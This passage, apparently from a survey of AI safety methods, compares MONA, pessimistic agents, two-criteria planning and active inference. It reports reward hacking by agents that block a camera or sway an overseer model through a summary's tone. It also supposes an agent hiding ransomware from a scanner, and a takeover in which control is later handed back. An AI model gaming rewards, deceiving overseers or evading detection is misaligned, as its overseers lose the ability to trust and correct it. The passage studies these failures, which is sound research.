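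Camera Dropbox, the third experiment, is a grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for twice the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), by an independent researcher, reports the final rates from data that DeepMind released. Under ordinary training, agents trained with the PPO algorithm blocked the camera and collected both rewards 91.5% of the time, and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. Under MONA, they did the intended task 99.9% of the time and never blocked the camera to collect both rewards.

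In that comparison, MONA used perfect approval, calculated from a policy that already did the task properly. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the approval, the agent needed to count rewards over more steps to do the task well. Counting more steps also made hacking more likely, but even with large errors they found a number of steps that gave good performance without hacking.

Heath replaced the perfect approval with two small classifiers, one that predicted whether behaviour would turn out as intended and one that predicted whether it would turn into hacking. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings were run only once. An agent that mostly fails has little opportunity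 to hack, so this result can't show whether learned approval is safe.

### Where the foresight comes from

MONA's safety depends on the overseer predicting the value of an action instead of observing what it leads to. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and used the reward for the copy's decision as approval. The agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summary, and reward hacking returned.

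Even expert predictions can cause this problem. If the overseer used a prediction market to forecast the agent's reward, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why. At the extreme, an overseer who waited for the real outcome and based approval on it would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

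How much skill an agent loses under MONA therefore depends on how much the overseer can foresee. If the overseer has perfect foresight, MONA finds the best policy. If approval equals the return that an expert would earn after the action, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert because, unlike an imitator, it can improve on the expert's choice at each step. But an action whose value no overseer can see gets no approval. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

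In 2025, MONA's designers advised developers not to use it for the systems of the time, because people could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking. They designed it for agents that could learn to evade detection. For example, an agent rewarded for making money might discover ransomware, and its developers might penalise it whenever a scanner found malicious code in its messages. Ordinary training could then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. MONA training would not encourage this, because compressing the code would not look useful to an overseer.

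MONA doesn't prevent hacking within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Designers have to make the steps small enough to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable agent. Richard Ngo has questioned the value of myopic training because a model trained this way might still learn to plan internally. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method removes only the incentive that training provides. A model that already has a different goal could still carry out a long plan to achieve it.

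### Assuming the worst plausible model

In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, how the method compares with conservatism, the idea that an agent should be cautious about anything new. MONA limits how much later reward can influence an action. A conservative agent can plan any distance ahead, but it is cautious about plans whose success depends on untested beliefs.

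Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent of this kind. It considers many world models and updates the probability of each as it gains experience. To make a decision, it takes the most probable models in order until their combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$. It then chooses the policy that does best in the worst of them:

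$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of selected models and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true.

Suppose the sorting robot gives a probability of 60% to the model in which reward depends on what the camera sees, and 40% to the one in which reward depends on the contents of the bin. With $\beta=0.5$ it considers only the camera model, so it covers the camera. With $\beta=0.95$ it considers both models. Covering the camera earns nothing in the bin model, which is the worse case, while sorting earns 8 in either, so the robot sorts. An agent that maximised expected reward might cover the camera for a day to find out which model is right, but this robot has no reason to. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument about tampering informally and don't claim to have settled the matter.

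A pessimistic agent avoids trying new things, so it also has a mentor, such as a person, who can choose an action for it. At each step, the agent samples a world model and a model of the mentor according to their current probabilities, and uses them to calculate the return the mentor would get. The agent defers to the mentor if this return exceeds its own worst-case return by more than a small random amount, or if every plan has a worst-case return of zero.

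Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor, while the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, heads earns a reward of 1, tails earns 0.5, and the mentor flips a fair coin. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any event $E$ that the agent's models can recognise, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most

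$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world model $\mu$. To prove this, Cohen and Hutter imagine a second world that matches the real one until $E$ happens, after which reward is zero forever. $c_E$ is the initial probability of this second model divided by that of the true one. Until $E$ happens, no observation can distinguish the two models, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent always keeps both in its set. Any plan that causes $E$ then has a worst case of zero. As with quantilisers, the designers don't have to describe the event.

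The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic for the theorem to give a useful limit. If $w(\mu)$ and $c_E$ are both 0.01, a $\beta$ of 0.99 limits the probability to at most 100, which is uninformative because probabilities never exceed 1. A limit of 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.999999. Letting the mentor act for a while at the start can help, because the observations would raise the probability of the true model.

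The best objection to pessimistic agents is that their caution about new events applies to good ones, such as a cure for a disease, as well as to new kinds of accident. Cohen and Hutter reply that people often miss patterns that are 99% certain given the evidence, so even a very pessimistic agent should find ways to outperform a human mentor. This claim remains a conjecture for complex environments. They also cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

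The agent can run only with very simple sets of models. Practical versions, such as a cautious ensemble, compare only a few models and offer no protection if all of them are wrong in the same way.

### Judging how a plan proceeds

The rules so far limit how an agent uses a score for results. Byrnes has sketched an agent that also scores the way a plan unfolds. The agent rates how well each plan fits the descriptions "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", then combines the two ratings and picks a plan that does well on both.

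The second description applies throughout the plan. An agent that only wants people to be in control at the end could take over, make its paperclips and then hand control back. An agent that wants people to *remain* in control would reject that plan, even though it ends in the same state as a plan in which people never lose control.

If the agent adds up its judgments of a plan and the score for paperclips has no upper limit, enough paperclips can outweigh any loss of human control. An agent that first rejects every plan below some standard of human control avoids this problem. But if it is unsure how a plan will affect people's control, a high standard might rule out every useful plan.

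Byrnes disputes a common objection, that a capable agent would drop the second aim because it gets in the way of the first. One argument for it is that an agent wastes resources if its choices don't follow from a consistent ranking of outcomes. For example, someone who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back, ends up with the same pizza and less money. Byrnes answers that this is wasteful only if the person cares about nothing except which pizza they end up with. They might also enjoy making the waiter run back and forth. Similarly, an agent that cares about how things happen is not making a mistake when it gives up some paperclips.

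The agent also would not choose to delete its second aim, as long as it judges that plan by both aims, because removing its concern for human control would probably reduce human control. The objection is stronger if the agent's concepts are imprecise. An agent that searches through many plans may find one that matches its learned idea of "humans in control" even though people only appear to be in charge. Further training that rewards paperclips could also weaken the second aim. Byrnes keeps the first aim because he expects powerful AI to care about the distant future to some extent. He has not shown how to write either description as code or how to make a trained agent adopt it.

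### Whether active inference is a real alternative

Active inference, a theory of the brain that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, seems to do without reward. The agent has a model of what causes its observations, along with a probability distribution $P(o)$ that is high for the observations it prefers. It chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy:

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln P(o)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s\mid\pi)\big)\Big]$$

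$Q$ stands for the agent's predictions. The first term is low when the agent expects observations it prefers. The second term is the amount the agent expects to learn about the hidden state $s$, and subtracting it encourages the agent to explore.

The preference term is equivalent to a reward. For any reward $r(o)$ over a finite set of observations, if $P(o)$ is proportional to $e^{r(o)}$, then $\ln P(o)$ equals $r(o)$ minus a constant. An agent that minimises $G$ therefore maximises expected reward plus expected information. The theory adds the information term and a fixed weighting of information against reward.

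That term can sometimes prevent tampering. Suppose the sorting robot prefers to see a full bin with $P=0.9$ and an empty one with $P=0.1$, and expects a day of sorting to fill the bin 80% of the time. Covering the camera guarantees that the robot sees a full bin but gives it no information, so $G$ is $-\ln 0.9 = 0.11$. For sorting, the preference term is 0.54 and the information gained from seeing the real bin is 0.50, so $G$ is $0.54 - 0.50 = 0.04$. The robot sorts because that has the lower $G$. If it prefers the full bin with $P=0.99$, $G$ becomes 0.01 for covering and 0.43 for sorting, so it covers the camera.

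Critics have asked why an agent that minimises surprise doesn't sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. The usual answer is that the agent's preferences make a dark room an unlikely observation. This answer works, but the preferences then serve the same purpose as reward in other methods, so the designer still has to get them right.

### One river crossing under each rule

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a river. It can wait for a ferry, which is safe and worth 5, take a bridge, which is worth 8, or drive over the ice. The robot's world model predicts that crossing the ice is worth 10, but the ice is thin and the true value is −10. People who make this delivery take the ferry 89% of the time, the bridge 10% and the ice 1%.

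The robot assigns a 97% probability to the ice holding and 3% to it breaking. The ice scores 9.4 on average across both possibilities, still more than the bridge. The overseer rates the ferry 5, the bridge 7 and the ice 1. The agent with two criteria gives a plan 5 extra points if it keeps to an approved route, and the ice isn't one.

| Rule | Choice | Average true value | What would change the choice |
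|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise predicted reward | Ice | −10 | A correct estimate for the ice |
| Imitate | Same proportions as people | 5.15 | Different demonstrators |
| Quantilise, $q=0.1$ | Bridge 90%, ice 10% | 6.2 | With $q=0.01$ it always takes the ice |
| Follow approval | Bridge | 8 | An overseer who thinks the ice is thick, or doesn't trust the bridge |
| Pessimism, $\beta=0.99$ | Bridge | 8 | With $\beta=0.95$ it ignores the risk and takes the ice |
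| Two criteria | Bridge | 8 | With less than 1.4 extra points it takes the ice |
| Active inference | Ice | −10 | Preferences that weigh a broken robot much more heavily |

The active-inference agent has another reason to choose the ice, because crossing it reveals whether it holds. The three rules that always choose the bridge each use information that the maximiser lacks or gives little weight: the overseer's judgment, the unlikely model in which the ice breaks, or the list of approved routes. Imitation and quantilisation need no warning about the ice, but they sometimes cross it.

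That difference grows if the robot makes the delivery every day. Assuming the robot can continue after an accident, an imitator has a 26% chance of driving onto the ice at least once in 30 deliveries. The quantiliser has a 96% chance, even though it earns more than the imitator on an average day.
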